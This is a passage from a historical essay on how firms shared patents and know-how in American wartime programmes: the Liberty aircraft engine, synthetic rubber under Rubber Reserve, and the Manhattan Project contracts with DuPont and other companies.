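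The War Department ordered 22,500 Liberty engines and divided the work among Packard, Lincoln, Ford, Cadillac, Buick and Marmon, according to *Liberty L-12 Aviation Models*. Packard and Lincoln built 6,500 each, Ford 3,950, General Motors' Cadillac and Buick 2,528 between them, and Marmon 1,000. These figures come from The Henry Ford's *Research Guide*, and their sum, 20,478, matches the total in *Notes on the Liberty Aircraft Engine*. The factories delivered 3,878 engines in October 1918 alone and kept producing into early 1919, so about a third of the engines came after the armistice.

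Ford's greatest contribution was the cylinders it made. The original method was to bore each one out of solid steel, but Ford found a way to make them from steel tubing. It delivered 415,377 cylinders before the armistice. Its own engines needed fewer than 50,000, so nearly all of the rest must have gone to the other makers or into stock as spares. One firm's improvement in manufacturing could benefit the others because they were all building the same engine.

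Car makers still had a lot to learn. Lincoln bought 91,807 special tools. Between September 1917 and mid-July 1918 the government ordered 1,398 engine changes, more than four a day, and each could require new tools or rebuilding half-finished engines. Some makers ignored the orders.

The harder problem was finding aircraft to put the engine in. Officials had chosen European designs built for other engines, most of them lighter and less powerful than the Liberty. The sample DH-4 reached New York on 18 July 1917 without an engine or guns. Engineers had to redesign it to take American equipment, and did not settle on a standard model until 8 April 1918. By the end of October, factories had built well over 10,000 engines but only a little over 3,000 DH-4s, which needed one engine each.

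The navy had an easier time. Rear Admiral D. W. Taylor, who wrote the introduction to Knappen's book, recalled that it had planned all its service aircraft around the Liberty engine, including large flying boats with two or three engines. It never had to wait for engines. The army adopted the same approach late. In January 1918 a French engineer, Captain Lepère, began designing a two-seat fighter around the Liberty at Packard's factory. The fighter performed very well, and the army ordered 3,525, but only seven sample aircraft existed when the war ended.

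The engine's success is evidence for lending engineers and giving many factories a single design, but it is little evidence about patents. Including engines in the pool might not have helped much, at least in the first year. Wright-Martin could not license the Hispano-Suiza engine to others, and made about 2,500 of them itself between July 1917 and July 1918. H. C. Dickinson, a physicist at the Bureau of Standards, told Hughes he did not think other plants could have been equipped to make it in less than a year.

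### What the investigators found

In April 1918 the Senate's military committee called the air programme "gravely disappointing" and accused officials of misleading the public, according to a newspaper report headlined *Air Program Is Disappointing*. A Senate subcommittee then heard hundreds of witnesses, and its report of 22 August criticised delay, waste and the failure to adopt successful European types. The government responded within a week by putting Ryan in charge of the whole air service.

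Hughes signed his 182-page *Report of the aircraft inquiry* (1918) on 25 October, seventeen days before the armistice. He found no large-scale theft. He recommended prosecuting three officers for dealing, on the government's behalf, with businesses they had an interest in, according to a cable in the Press' *America at War* (1918). He also wanted a court martial for an officer accused of confidentially advising his former business associates.

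That officer was Colonel Edward Deeds, who had run the division that bought equipment for the army's aircraft. According to the website Balloons to Drones, his division gave his former company, Dayton-Wright, almost $35,000,000 in contracts. One was a cost-plus contract for 4,000 bombers, awarded when the company was in its sixth month. Barnes (1921) defended him in *The Vindication of Squier and Deeds*. The case shows a difficulty with borrowing staff from industry, since the people who understood manufacturing well enough to place the orders often had friends or money in the firms that received them.

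Hughes traced the chief waste to types of aircraft the army had started and abandoned. One was the Bristol Fighter, an effective British two-seater with a 275-horsepower engine. Curtiss received an order for 2,000, and the army's engineers decided to fit the 400-horsepower Liberty engine instead. A parts maker testified that about 900 of his 1,700 drawings changed. Government engineers first ran the redesign, then shared control with Curtiss, then left Curtiss responsible without letting it correct the basic faults. One aircraft caught fire on a test flight around 1 April 1918, and the army dropped the type in June, having lost nearly $6,500,000 before salvage.

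Witnesses disagreed about whom to blame. William Potter, the assistant director of aircraft production, attributed the failure entirely to "a lack of detailed knowledge of aeronautical design" among those in charge. A parts manufacturer thought Curtiss could have built the Bristol without changing the design, since the British were using it successfully. Potter replied that the original design would have failed even more badly.

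Accounts also differ on why the army cancelled its order for the Spad, a French single-seat fighter, but neither of the two reasons given involves patents. Curtiss had contracted in September 1917 to build 3,000 of them. William Morgan, who had worked for Curtiss, said the company had almost finished the 2,600 drawings needed for the first 750 when the army cancelled, and that those aircraft could have been ready in March. He believed the army cancelled because the Liberty engine would not fit. The army said that General Pershing, who commanded the American forces in France, had advised leaving single-seat fighters to the Europeans.

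### Drawings and designers

The pool did remove the intended legal obstacle. According to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, the pool soon held nearly 200 patents, and the government did not have to negotiate over each one separately or litigate in the Court of Claims. That made it easier to bring in companies such as Fisher Body, which had never built aircraft. Not every firm thought it needed the pool, and Charles Kettering of Dayton-Wright testified that his company had signed under compulsion.

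But a newcomer with a licence still had to learn how to build the aircraft. Fisher's workers stood idle waiting for information about the DH-4, and a witness said the company was three months behind Dayton-Wright because the information had taken longer to reach it. Standard Aircraft had built no DH-4s by late March 1918 because it lacked drawings. Dayton-Wright itself had spent six months trying to get details from the Signal Corps. According to *American Failure*, Dayton-Wright eventually built 3,106 DH-4s, Fisher 1,600 and Standard 140.

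Manufacturers had trouble getting drawings even for an American design that had been in production for years. The Liberty Iron Works, which had a government order, struggled to get blueprints and small parts from Curtiss. Its witness blamed the cross-licence agreement and said that some of the prints it received were bad. The Engel Aircraft Company, which never signed the agreement, deposited $2,500 with Curtiss to get blueprints and later recovered $2,000. Another witness said that Curtiss had demanded $75,000 for the plans of its JN-4 trainer. The 1917 agreement had set the price of using a patent, but Curtiss could still bargain over the know-how.

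No American firm could have taught another to design a fighter, because none of them knew how. The country's few able aeronautical engineers had not worked close to the war and did not know what pilots at the front needed. In August 1918, more than a year after the pool began, Potter told the senators that he knew of only two people in the United States, both recently arrived from Europe, who could design a successful battle plane on their own.

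## How were rubber patents and know-how shared?

### Why an oil company held the patents

The aircraft makers had pooled their patents but mostly bargained privately over know-how. The rubber programme needed firms to share both. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the most important American patents on synthetic rubber but had never made rubber in quantity. Its German partner, the chemical company IG Farben, had that experience but shared little of it.

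Standard's involvement in rubber grew out of its interest in petrol. In the 1920s it wanted IG Farben's methods for making petrol from coal, because they might also yield more petrol from crude oil. *Synthetic Rubber*, a study by the economist Robert Solo (1959) for a Senate subcommittee, describes a series of agreements, the most important from 1927 and 1929. Standard gained control of the process outside Germany. IG Farben received 546,011 Standard shares and a 20 per cent stake in the company that would license the process. Solo values the shares at $65 million, while the chemistry teaching site pslc.ws puts them at about $35 million. The two companies also agreed not to compete. Standard would keep to oil and IG Farben to chemicals, except in Germany, where IG Farben would also make fuel from coal.

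Chemicals made from oil involved both companies' businesses, so in 1930 the companies set up a joint venture, Jasco, to develop and license processes for making them. Whichever company contributed a process kept a five-eighths interest in it, and the other received three-eighths. At first the arrangement did not cover synthetic rubber, because IG Farben made the main ingredient, a gas called butadiene, from coal and limestone. Once IG Farben worked out how to make butadiene from oil and oil gas, the arrangement covered its rubber too, and Standard acquired a minority share. IG Farben had two main types of synthetic rubber. Buna S, made from butadiene and styrene, could replace natural rubber in tyres. Buna N, made from butadiene and acrylonitrile, resisted oil and suited special uses. The wartime programme made Buna S under the name GR-S, short for Government Rubber-Styrene.

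For several years Standard could do little with its share. The Nazi government had made synthetic rubber part of its plan for self-sufficiency, and IG Farben said it would have to consult Berlin before planning any production in the United States. In October 1938 a Standard memorandum finally reported that the German government would allow technical discussions with foreigners. An IG Farben director had proposed selling the process to the cartel that controlled natural rubber, which might have paid well to keep the process off the market. Frank Howard, who ran Standard's research and patent dealings, opposed the idea.

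The war ended the partnership. In the last week of September 1939 Howard met Fritz Ringer of IG Farben at The Hague, and they divided the jointly held patents by territory. Standard got the United States and the British and French empires, and IG Farben got the rest of the world. Ringer had brought assignments for most of the patents but not for Buna S or Buna N, according to the federal district court in *Standard Oil Co. v. Markham* (1945). By Howard's account, IG Farben had not yet asked its government for permission to hand those over, though Ringer admitted it was obliged to.

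The settlement transferred no know-how. In a wartime statement, printed in the record of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, IG Farben said that it "never gave technical information to the Americans" about buna and that the 1939 agreement had given them only their share of the patents. The company was defending itself against the suggestion that it had helped an enemy, and its claim was overstated. Solo reports that German experts visited American tyre makers in 1938 and 1939 with test results, sample tyres and advice on compounding, the mixing of rubber with other ingredients before it is shaped. But in 1940 IG Farben refused to describe its equipment for making buna, even though Standard was telling it everything about butyl, a synthetic rubber that Standard's chemists had invented in 1937.

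The engineers Donald Green and Willard Asbury, who had both worked for Standard, gave a similar account in a 1985 interview, *A. Donald Green and Willard C. Asbury*. Asbury recalled that the company had to develop its own way of making GR-S. The chemist Byron Vanderbilt did this in November 1939, after a German colleague helped him read an IG Farben patent application before the patent was issued. In it he found the key ingredient, mercaptan, a sulphur compound that modifies the reaction. Standard had a pilot plant running by the following May and a commercial one a year later. The commercial plant made five or ten tons a day, less than half a per cent of American demand for rubber in 1941.

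### The quarrel with the tyre makers

Standard wanted to sell butadiene, so it needed the tyre makers to adopt its rubber. When the president of Goodyear asked for an exclusive licence, Howard refused because it would alienate the others. Solo remarks that if exclusive control by Goodyear was dangerous, exclusive control by Standard presumably was too.

Firestone and U.S. Rubber took licences for Buna S. Goodyear and Goodrich preferred their own rubbers, Chemigum and Ameripol. Goodrich was spending $300,000 on a plant to make tyres containing at least 50 per cent Ameripol, according to *Rubber Ersatz Home Grown*, a 1940 article in *Time*. Standard regarded both products as modifications of Buna N. In 1941 it served both companies formal notice of patent infringement and offered them licences for Buna S. Both eventually accepted Buna S.

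Standard had first tried to organise the industry itself. In January 1940 it proposed a joint company that would own the patents and make the rubber. Standard would keep 51 per cent of the shares and offer the rest to the tyre makers. It wanted to keep control because the tyre makers might only use synthetic rubber as a threat to hold down the price of natural rubber, and never develop it properly. The Army and Navy Munitions Board, which planned for wartime supplies, had no money to offer but sent a letter endorsing the idea at Standard's request. Standard dropped the plan three months later, ostensibly because it might not survive an antitrust suit. It then suggested a cross-licensing system in which all the patent owners would share royalties and Standard would get the largest part, but this plan also failed.

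This second plan looked much like the aircraft pool of 1917. But in early 1940 the tyre makers had little reason to hurry, because synthetic rubber cost more than natural rubber and no large government order was in prospect.

### What ended the deadlock

The loss of Asian rubber gave rival firms a reason to cooperate, since tyre makers could run out of raw material. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 and by April 1942 had cut off 97 per cent of the American rubber supply, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* by the economist Alexander Field (2023). The stockpile peaked that month at 634,152 long tons, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use.

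Standard and the four big tyre makers signed an agreement on Buna S on 19 December, twelve days after Pearl Harbor. *Time* reported that they had done so "thanks largely to nudges from the Department of Justice". The department's antitrust case against Standard ended on 25 March 1942 in a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement.

Thurman Arnold, who ran the department's Antitrust Division, also took his case to the public. He testified that month before a Senate committee chaired by Harry Truman, where he blamed the rubber shortage on the cartel between Standard and IG Farben. He accused Standard of hiding butyl from the military to keep it for itself. Standard's executives denied this, and some evidence supports them. Howard later wrote that the head of the company's chemical laboratories had described Buna S, Buna N and butyl to the Munitions Board on 12 January 1939. Howard was an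 interested party writing from memory, but he gave an exact date and named the person who went.

Arnold had a stronger case when he objected to Standard's control over other people's choices, as with the infringement notices of 1941. Solo adds that a large collection of patents can discourage competitors even if its owner never refuses a licence. Standard had also acquired from IG Farben a process for making butadiene from alcohol, which competed with Standard's own plans to make it from oil. In May 1942, amid a public dispute over which raw material to use, Standard's president offered the government the alcohol process free for the rest of the war, but admitted that the company had no commercial experience with it.

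Arnold went further in a July 1942 memorandum, alleging that people connected with Standard's patent partnerships held key government positions and were steering the rubber programme towards their former associates. He described the evidence as circumstantial. Solo, reading the same record in the 1950s, found no conspiracy. He thought the big companies dominated the programme because they had created it when no government agency could have.

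The seizure of German patents came too late to explain the December agreement, though the companies may have expected it. The Alien Property Custodian was the official who took over enemy property in the United States. His first vesting order, listed in the National Archives' *Office of Alien Property Records (RG 131)*, covered IG Farben's interests in Jasco and in another company it had owned jointly with Standard, along with all patents in those companies' names. Standard insisted that it owned the buna patents and sued to get them back.

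In 1943 Standard, without giving up its claim, granted Rubber Reserve a free licence for the life of the Buna S patents, so the government could use Buna S whichever side won the lawsuit. Rubber Reserve could issue permanent free licences to any company that helped the war programme and licensed its own patents in return. According to a Nuremberg trial document in the Mazal Library, the federal courts found after the war that the dealings at The Hague had been "sham transactions designed to create an appearance of Jersey ownership". On that view, Standard had been threatening American competitors with patents that both parties to the deal still regarded as German.

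### The agreements

Rubber Reserve had to secure the use of many patents before anyone knew which would matter. It chose to negotiate a separate agreement for each branch of the industry. Where it paid a royalty during the war, it paid a flat rate and let the companies divide the money. It could have seized all the patents and left the owners to claim compensation in court, but the companies would have resisted strongly. It could also have pooled the patents and let arbitrators set the royalties later, but until then neither the owners nor the government would have known how much the royalties would be.

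| Date | Subject | Companies | Wartime royalty | How information moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **19 December 1941** | Buna S (GR-S) | Standard and the four big tyre makers | None | Directly, through a committee |
| **5 February 1942** | Butadiene | Oil and chemical companies | ⅛ cent a pound | Through a technical adviser, but directly among the main oil companies |
| **4 March 1942** | Styrene | Oil and chemical companies | ⅛ cent a pound | Through the technical adviser |
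| **15 May 1942** | Butyl | Standard, licensing Rubber Reserve and its contractors | None | From Standard, for reasonable compensation |
| **3 July 1942** | Compounding | The four big tyre makers | None | Directly, through a committee |

Solo's text dates the main butadiene agreement to 5 September 1942. But he also reprints part of an official report on the industry, prepared in 1950 by the presidential assistant John Steelman, that dates both this agreement and a supplementary one to 5 February. The report lists the later amendments to each agreement separately, so September is probably a mistake.

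The December agreement soon led to a common product. Under the original plan, each tyre maker would have made whatever synthetic rubber it liked for its own use. On 26 March 1942 the companies and the government agreed on a single recipe for GR-S, according to the Library of Congress. Asbury believed it was Standard's recipe, because Vanderbilt had disclosed his laboratory results to the exchange committee. Asbury was speaking more than forty years later, however, and was not certain. With a single recipe, an improvement at one plant was more likely to work at the others.

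Rubber Reserve could also pass the five companies' information to other firms in the programme if those firms shared their own. It later signed direct agreements with many more rubber companies. Each company licensed its patents on general-purpose buna rubber for free, received the same rights to the others' patents, and reported its technical results under a uniform system.

The compounding agreement covered formulas that the tyre makers had often kept secret instead of patenting. The four companies would not pay each other for these formulas, but each would learn from the other three.

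The arrangements for butadiene and styrene were less generous. Rubber Reserve paid the producer ⅛ cent a pound on top of its costs, and patent owners could claim no more than this. The supplementary butadiene agreement gave the war programme a low rate but let the oil companies charge three times as much on private business. A new producer using their processes would pay them ⅛ cent a pound on butadiene sold to Rubber Reserve while the main agreement lasted, ³⁄₁₆ cent on the same sales after it ended, and ⅜ cent on any butadiene it used itself or sold elsewhere. On 100 million pounds, the royalty would be $125,000, $187,500 or $375,000.

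Standard also protected its post-war royalties on butyl. After the war, a licensee would pay 5 per cent of its net sales until total production reached 100,000 long tons, 4 per cent until it reached 200,000, and 3 per cent after that. The total included butyl already made, so royalty-free wartime production would lower the later rate.

Other contracts dealt with new inventions. Rubber Reserve would pay for a company's research only if the company first gave it free rights to any resulting patents on synthetic rubber. Rubber Reserve could extend those rights to other firms.

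These agreements let the companies begin work without negotiating over every patent, and they limited what the government would owe. It is harder to establish whether the limit was a good price. Solo points out that neither Rubber Reserve nor the companies ever explained how they had decided the royalties were reasonable.

### A committee for a few firms, one adviser for the others

On the committees, engineers from a handful of companies could share their findings directly. Solo criticises much of the programme, but he concedes that this worked well enough while only those companies were involved. The main oil companies made a similar arrangement for butadiene. Under the supplementary agreement, Standard, Shell, Phillips, Universal Oil Products and two engineering firms licensed one another without charge and exchanged information directly.

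Everyone else in butadiene and styrene had to exchange technical information through the technical adviser, Edward Weidlein. Each company submitted its information to him. A company that wanted something from another had to know that the information existed, ask for it and justify the request. Weidlein could pass on whatever he thought "necessary or desirable" and withhold the rest. No company could search the others' submissions, so one with a badly fouled reactor might never learn that a competitor had solved the same problem. Newcomers were worst off because they knew least about what to ask for.

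Weidlein also had little time for the work. He directed the Mellon Institute, a research organisation in Pittsburgh, and was only a part-time technical consultant to Rubber Reserve. He had no technical staff under him there, and he was supposed to mediate patent disputes as well.

Weidlein, the programme's adviser, had great influence, as his handling of a Soviet offer shows. The Soviet Union had been making synthetic rubber on a large scale for ten years, and in February 1942 it proposed a full exchange of information, including experts, blueprints and production data. Rubber Reserve passed the offer to Weidlein, who shelved it. When a presidential committee later asked him why, he gave no clear answer, but mentioned that people in the industry were doubtful and that an exchange might have made it harder to get the companies to cooperate. The programme relied so heavily on voluntary cooperation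 that he was reluctant to risk it, even for information that might have been valuable. An American mission eventually went to the Soviet Union in December 1942, after the main decisions about the plants had been made.

The sharing was also confined to the programme. The technical reports went to named people on fixed distribution lists, who were bound by secrecy agreements with Rubber Reserve. In *General Tire & Rubber Co. v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (1972), a patent case between two of the participants, Firestone argued that some of these reports had already made an invention public. Chief Judge Battisti rejected the argument because the public had never had access to the reports.

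### The plants

Pooling was easier because the companies did not own the factories. In November 1940 Jesse Jones, the federal lending chief, planned for the government to pay 75 per cent of the cost and the companies 25 per cent. By 21 May 1941, when officials met the companies, the plan was for the government to pay for everything and own the factories through another of its corporations. A private company would design, build and run each factory, and the government would repay the company's manufacturing costs and add a fixed fee for every pound it made.

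These terms covered four tyre makers and a planned 40,000 tons of rubber a year. After Pearl Harbor, Rubber Reserve kept the basic arrangement but raised the target to 400,000 tons in January 1942 and towards 700,000 by March. It brought in more oil and chemical companies to supply the ingredients. Smaller rubber firms had to wait until the summer, when General Tire and two cooperatives formed by smaller firms each received permission to build a plant producing 30,000 tons a year.

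The operators did not bear the financial risk, and they would come out of the war with experience and trained staff, well placed to buy the plants.

The government bargained hard over money but left technical choices to the operators. Jones told the presidential committee that companies readily corrected unclear contracts because "nobody is going to buck the Government". But Rubber Reserve had no engineers who could judge whether a company's process was the best available. At the meeting in May 1941 someone suggested hiring a leading engineer to advise on the programme or run it, but nothing came of it. Each company could therefore build its own patented methods into a government-owned plant, which would give it an advantage when the plant came up for sale, since any other buyer might need a licence from it.

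### What an operator gained from a better process

The way Rubber Reserve paid for butadiene and styrene gave some operators a reason to avoid improvements. For example, a company that made 100 million pounds of butadiene a year by its own patented process would receive $125,000 in royalties at ⅛ cent a pound, and no other company would have a claim on the money.

Suppose a competitor has a process that costs half a cent a pound less. Adopting it would save $500,000 a year, but the government repays only what the operator spends, so the whole saving goes to the government. The operator's fee stays the same, and the competitor can now claim part of the $125,000, or all of it if the plant uses only the competitor's patents. The operator would therefore lose money by making the plant more efficient. Letting the operator keep a quarter of the saving would have covered even the largest possible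 loss.

The company would have gained no more by improving its own process, because making butadiene at a lower cost did not change the fee or the royalty. Solo concludes that the government was relying on "company charity" for technical progress.

That is too strong, because the companies received both payments by the pound, so a process that raised output could be profitable even if one that only cut costs was not. A company that hoped to buy its plant after the war also had some reason to make it efficient. The royalty problem did not arise for GR-S, which was royalty-free. It also should not have mattered much when the main oil companies used one another's butadiene processes, since they had agreed to license them free. It applied most clearly to a company outside that group with its own patented process. Solo's argument is also about what the contracts encouraged, and is not evidence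 that a particular company turned down a better process.

The agreements included a formal procedure for dividing the royalties. A company that thought another was using its patents would first ask the technical adviser to mediate. If that failed, the dispute would go to an arbitrator. The two companies would choose the arbitrator together or, if they could not agree, the senior judge of the federal appeals court in Washington would choose one. No company ever used this procedure. Standard, Shell, Phillips and Universal Oil Products divided most of the butadiene royalties among themselves. Standard went to court to force the chemical companies Dow and Monsanto to settle over styrene.

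## How did the Manhattan Project bring industrial firms into one programme?

### From research contracts to factories

The Manhattan Project asked firms to build plants for materials that existed only in laboratories, whereas the rubber companies built plants for a product that German factories were already making in quantity. By September 1943 American scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, and the government wanted a pound a day.

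The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) calls President Roosevelt's approval of uranium research in October 1939 the first of many decisions that led to the bomb. Universities did much of the early work. From 1940 they increasingly did it under research contracts from Bush's office that paid them whether or not they solved the problem. In a letter quoted in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, Bush explained that these contracts also could not restrict a laboratory's methods or require a performance bond, the usual guarantee that a contractor will finish the job.

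But university laboratories could not build factories. The Army Corps of Engineers began to take over in June 1942 through a new organisation, the Manhattan District, and General Leslie Groves took command in September. The army took on or replaced most of the research contracts. The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which was working out how to make plutonium, continued under a new army contract from May 1943.

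Scientists still had a large say in what to build. According to the official account of 1945, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, a small policy committee took the main decisions on the plutonium plant. It acted on advice from Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, and from two other committees. As in the rubber programme, the government paid for and owned the big plants, and companies ran them.

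### Why DuPont hesitated

Groves wanted DuPont because it was good at turning laboratory chemistry into large continuous processes, as it had recently done with nylon. When he visited the Chicago scientists in October 1942, several said they could design and build the plutonium plant themselves with 50 to 100 junior engineers and draftsmen. In his memoir, excerpted on the blog Isegoria, Groves called the idea absurd and noted that the job eventually took as many as 45,000 construction workers.

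The army only gradually told DuPont what the work was for. The government, the university and the company set out the steps in a joint memorandum, *1943 Memorandum Construction* (1943). In August and September 1942 DuPont lent chemical engineers to Chicago without learning the purpose of their work. On 3 October it agreed to help design a small plant for extracting a product, without knowing how Chicago would make the product or why. It learned about plutonium only in November, when the government asked for its opinion of the whole project. After three days in Chicago, its staff reported grave difficulties but no obviously fatal ones.

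DuPont did not want the job. Its president, Walter Carpenter, later called it "about equivalent to perpetual motion", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. The company knew chemistry, but no American firm had worked with nuclear physics. An accident could also be catastrophic. If the water cooling a reactor stopped for a few seconds and the safety devices failed, the remaining water would begin to boil within three seconds, and burning uranium could spread a cloud of radioactive smoke. DuPont's experience of the First World War also made it wary. It had supplied 40 per cent of the Allies' gunpowder, and critics had accused it of stirring up the war for profit.

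DuPont suggested that the government first compare making plutonium with the two other ways of getting material for a bomb. The government appointed a committee of five, including three DuPont employees, so the company's staff helped judge whether its project should go ahead. One of them, the chemical engineer Crawford Greenewalt, recalled in a Voices of the Manhattan Project interview that they inspected the work at Columbia, Chicago and California. The committee reported in December, and the government asked DuPont again. The company repeated its objections, the government insisted, and DuPont signed a preliminary contract on 21 December 1942.

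According to the museum's *Corporate Partners* (2014), it took a call from Roosevelt to persuade DuPont. In recollections the museum quotes elsewhere, Carpenter mentions only Groves, who told him that the President wanted the work to go ahead. Either way, the government relied on an appeal to patriotism. A threat to seize property would have achieved little, because the plant did not exist yet and the army mainly wanted the company's engineers and organisation.

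### The one-dollar contract

Carpenter wanted no fee and no patent rights. The contract included a fee of one dollar for what Groves, in another excerpt on Isegoria, called "purely legal reasons". The government would pay all the costs. DuPont estimated these at $329 million to design, build and equip the plant and $45 million to run it for the first year, according to the parts of the contract reprinted in the Aerospace Corporation's *Authority Review* (1985). DuPont would not vouch for the figures because it had not finished the designs. The government and DuPont agreed that speed, certainty of production and safety mattered more than cost.

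DuPont had given up any profit and refused to risk a loss. The government promised to bear any loss, damage or injury connected with the work, even if a DuPont employee was responsible. The only exception was bad faith or wilful misconduct by a corporate officer. The government would also defend any lawsuit and pay any judgment.

DuPont checked that the officials making these promises had the power to make them. Bush described the arrangement in a letter to Roosevelt, who initialled it, and the company kept a photographic copy. Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, told Stephane Groueff in 1965 that DuPont also wanted proof of the army's authority to sign contracts (*General Kenneth Nichols’s Interview*). Nobody had formally delegated this authority, although the army had been signing contracts for almost two years. The War Department produced a document delegating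 it in April 1944 and backdated it to September 1942.

DuPont kept no rights in new inventions made under the Hanford contract. But it brought its own patents, secret processes and know-how to the plant, and the government received only a free licence to use them there, for national defence. The government could not transfer that licence to a later owner of the plant. DuPont's competitors therefore gained no right to its chemical know-how through the bomb project.

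DuPont was also careful about credit for inventions. Before a DuPont employee signed a patent application, a University of Chicago representative had to state that the invention was not the university's. The company probably wanted to avoid appearing to have profited from Chicago's research. It also promised to stay out of the bomb business after the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

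Under these terms, DuPont had no royalties to lose and could choose a design on its merits, whereas an oil company producing butadiene could lose royalties by adopting a competitor's process. But DuPont also had no financial reward for doing the job well, so the government relied heavily on the company's patriotism and concern for its reputation.

### Fees and patents in the other contracts

Most of the large contractors accepted an ordinary fixed fee on top of their costs, including Kellex, which designed K-25, one of the two main uranium plants. Union Carbide received $75,000 a month to run K-25. Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, ran the other plant, Y-12. It received $22,500 a month, plus $7,500 a month for each of the first seven "racetracks" (large ovals of magnets and vacuum tanks that separated the uranium) and $4,000 a month for each one after that. With seven racetracks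 running, its fee was also $75,000 a month. These fees were small compared with the cost of the plants. Union Carbide's $900,000 a year was less than 0.2 per cent of the $512 million that K-25 cost.

Patent terms depended on the type of work. Many early research contracts let a company decide whether to patent an invention and keep ownership of it, while the government received a licence to use it for defence. In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt ordered officials to control the project through patents as far as they could. They renegotiated the old contracts, with effect from the original dates, so that the government decided who would own each invention. The patents volume of the Manhattan District's official history (Manhattan District, 1946) describes the terms the District used afterwards.

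| Type of contract | What the company kept |
|---|---|
| **Supplying standard products, or equipment made to the army's specifications** | All rights in its inventions |
| **Production with some development** | At least the only licence for uses outside the project's field, apart from the government's own, with the right to license others |
| **Production with research** | At least a non-exclusive licence for uses outside the field |
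| **Research** | No guaranteed rights |
| **DuPont's contract for Hanford** | No rights in new inventions, at its own request |

The words "at least" let officials give a company more, for instance when an invention grew out of its own know-how. General Electric at first insisted on owning any invention that was not important to the project. Some army engineers thought General Electric's clause was standard and copied it into other companies' contracts, and the patent staff had to renegotiate the contracts still in force.

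If one contractor lent an engineer to another, the host's contract determined who owned the engineer's inventions. Without this rule, a manufacturer might have gained exclusive rights to basic research by lending an engineer to a university laboratory.

By the end of 1946 the patent staff had recorded 5,600 inventions and were overseeing 2,424 contracts and subcontracts. These contracts settled rights between each firm and the government but, unlike the aircraft and rubber agreements, did not give the firms licences to one another's inventions.

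The law professor Picker (2014) points out that an enemy would hardly have respected an American patent on an atomic bomb. He agrees with the historian Alex Wellerstein that the government mainly wanted control of the atomic field after the war. Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* describes the patent system as an improvised attempt at legal control.

### Who did what, and who were rivals?

A bomb needed either plutonium or uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. The plutonium plant was at Hanford, in Washington State. The uranium plants were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the army built a town for about 75,000 people.

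| | Hanford | Y-12 | K-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Reactors turned uranium into plutonium, which chemical plants then extracted | Magnets separated uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238 | Uranium gas passed through porous barriers, the lighter molecules slightly faster |
| **Main research** | University of Chicago | University of California | Columbia University and Kellex |
| **Design and construction** | DuPont | Stone & Webster | Kellex designed it and J. A. Jones built it |
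| **Major suppliers** | Many metal and machine shops | General Electric, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers | Allis-Chalmers, Chrysler and Houdaille-Hershey |
| **Operator** | DuPont | Tennessee Eastman | Union Carbide |

Some of these companies competed in peacetime. DuPont and Union Carbide were both large chemical companies, and General Electric and Westinghouse were old rivals in electrical equipment. But the army gave them separate jobs. At Y-12, General Electric supplied the electrical power equipment, Westinghouse the vacuum tanks and their contents, and Allis-Chalmers the magnets. Their products had to fit together, but no company had to teach another how to make its products.

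The army usually chose one company for each difficult component. Nichols recalled that before he went to Allis-Chalmers, he visited another manufacturer about the pumps for K-25. Its managers complained that their people were overworked and close to breakdown, so the army officers left and tried the next firm on their list.

The firms that prepared uranium for the reactors were closer to being rivals doing the same work. Each reactor needed thousands of short uranium cylinders, called slugs, sealed in aluminium. DuPont approached about 40 machine shops in 1943 and found only one, Baker Brothers of Toledo, that seemed able to meet its requirements. The next year Baker Brothers and two other shops worked around the clock to make 48,000 slugs. A Chicago firm, Quality Hardware, sealed 28,913 of them successfully before DuPont moved the equipment to Hanford.

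These shops used their own buildings and most of their own machines, unlike the operators of the big plants. DuPont stationed staff at the main shops, and the Metallurgical Laboratory gave technical advice. According to the Aerospace Corporation, many of the firms helped develop methods that the government's own plants later used. DuPont collected what the shops learned, and they had little need to share it with one another.

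### Chicago's physicists and DuPont's engineers

The hardest cooperation in the plutonium project was between DuPont and the University of Chicago. The Chicago scientists had invented the process, but DuPont asked for full charge of the plutonium work at Oak Ridge, and Groves and Compton agreed. At Hanford, DuPont adapted Chicago's research for a factory and asked for more experiments as needed. DuPont could not act on a major technical decision until Chicago had reviewed and agreed to it. This gave the scientists influence over the design without making them responsible for construction.

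Greenewalt travelled between Chicago and DuPont's headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware, to turn the physicists' results into something engineers could use. He later said that people in Chicago "had not the remotest concept" of what building such a plant involved. The physicists had reason to be frustrated too, because a company that had known nothing about plutonium until November 1942 was now in charge of using their laboratory's discoveries.

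DuPont and the Chicago scientists disagreed about how much to experiment. After Chicago approved the first reactor design, DuPont planned to build the others exactly like it, but the scientists wanted each one to be different. According to Nichols, DuPont asked him whether he wanted plutonium or wanted "to advance the art", and he chose plutonium. DuPont also complained that too many Chicago scientists wanted to visit Hanford, so Compton agreed to approve each visit himself.

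The better idea sometimes came from outside DuPont. Early plans used helium gas to cool the reactors, but a Chicago group under the physicist Eugene Wigner favoured water. DuPont adopted water in 1943 after finding that a helium-cooled reactor would be hard to design, supply and build.

DuPont could not wait for a pilot plant to settle such questions. In February 1943 it began building a small reactor at Oak Ridge for the University of Chicago to operate, but it had to design Hanford at the same time. The small reactor had less than half a per cent of the planned capacity of one Hanford reactor, and it was cooled by air, while Hanford's reactors would be cooled by water. In DuPont's experience, going from a laboratory to a full-sized plant took more intermediate steps.

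Its caution proved most valuable in setting the number of uranium tubes. In September 1943 the design called for about 1,500 in each reactor. The parties already knew that by-products of the reaction might "poison" the reactor by absorbing neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, but they did not know how serious this would be. They also expected that radioactivity might make a reactor impossible to modify once it had run.

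DuPont's engineers left room for more uranium than the physicists' calculations required. John Wheeler, a physicist who had worked with the Chicago group before joining DuPont's effort, supported them because he worried that fission products would poison the reactor by absorbing neutrons. DuPont built the B Reactor, the first at Hanford, with 2,004 fuel tubes, about a third more than the earlier design.

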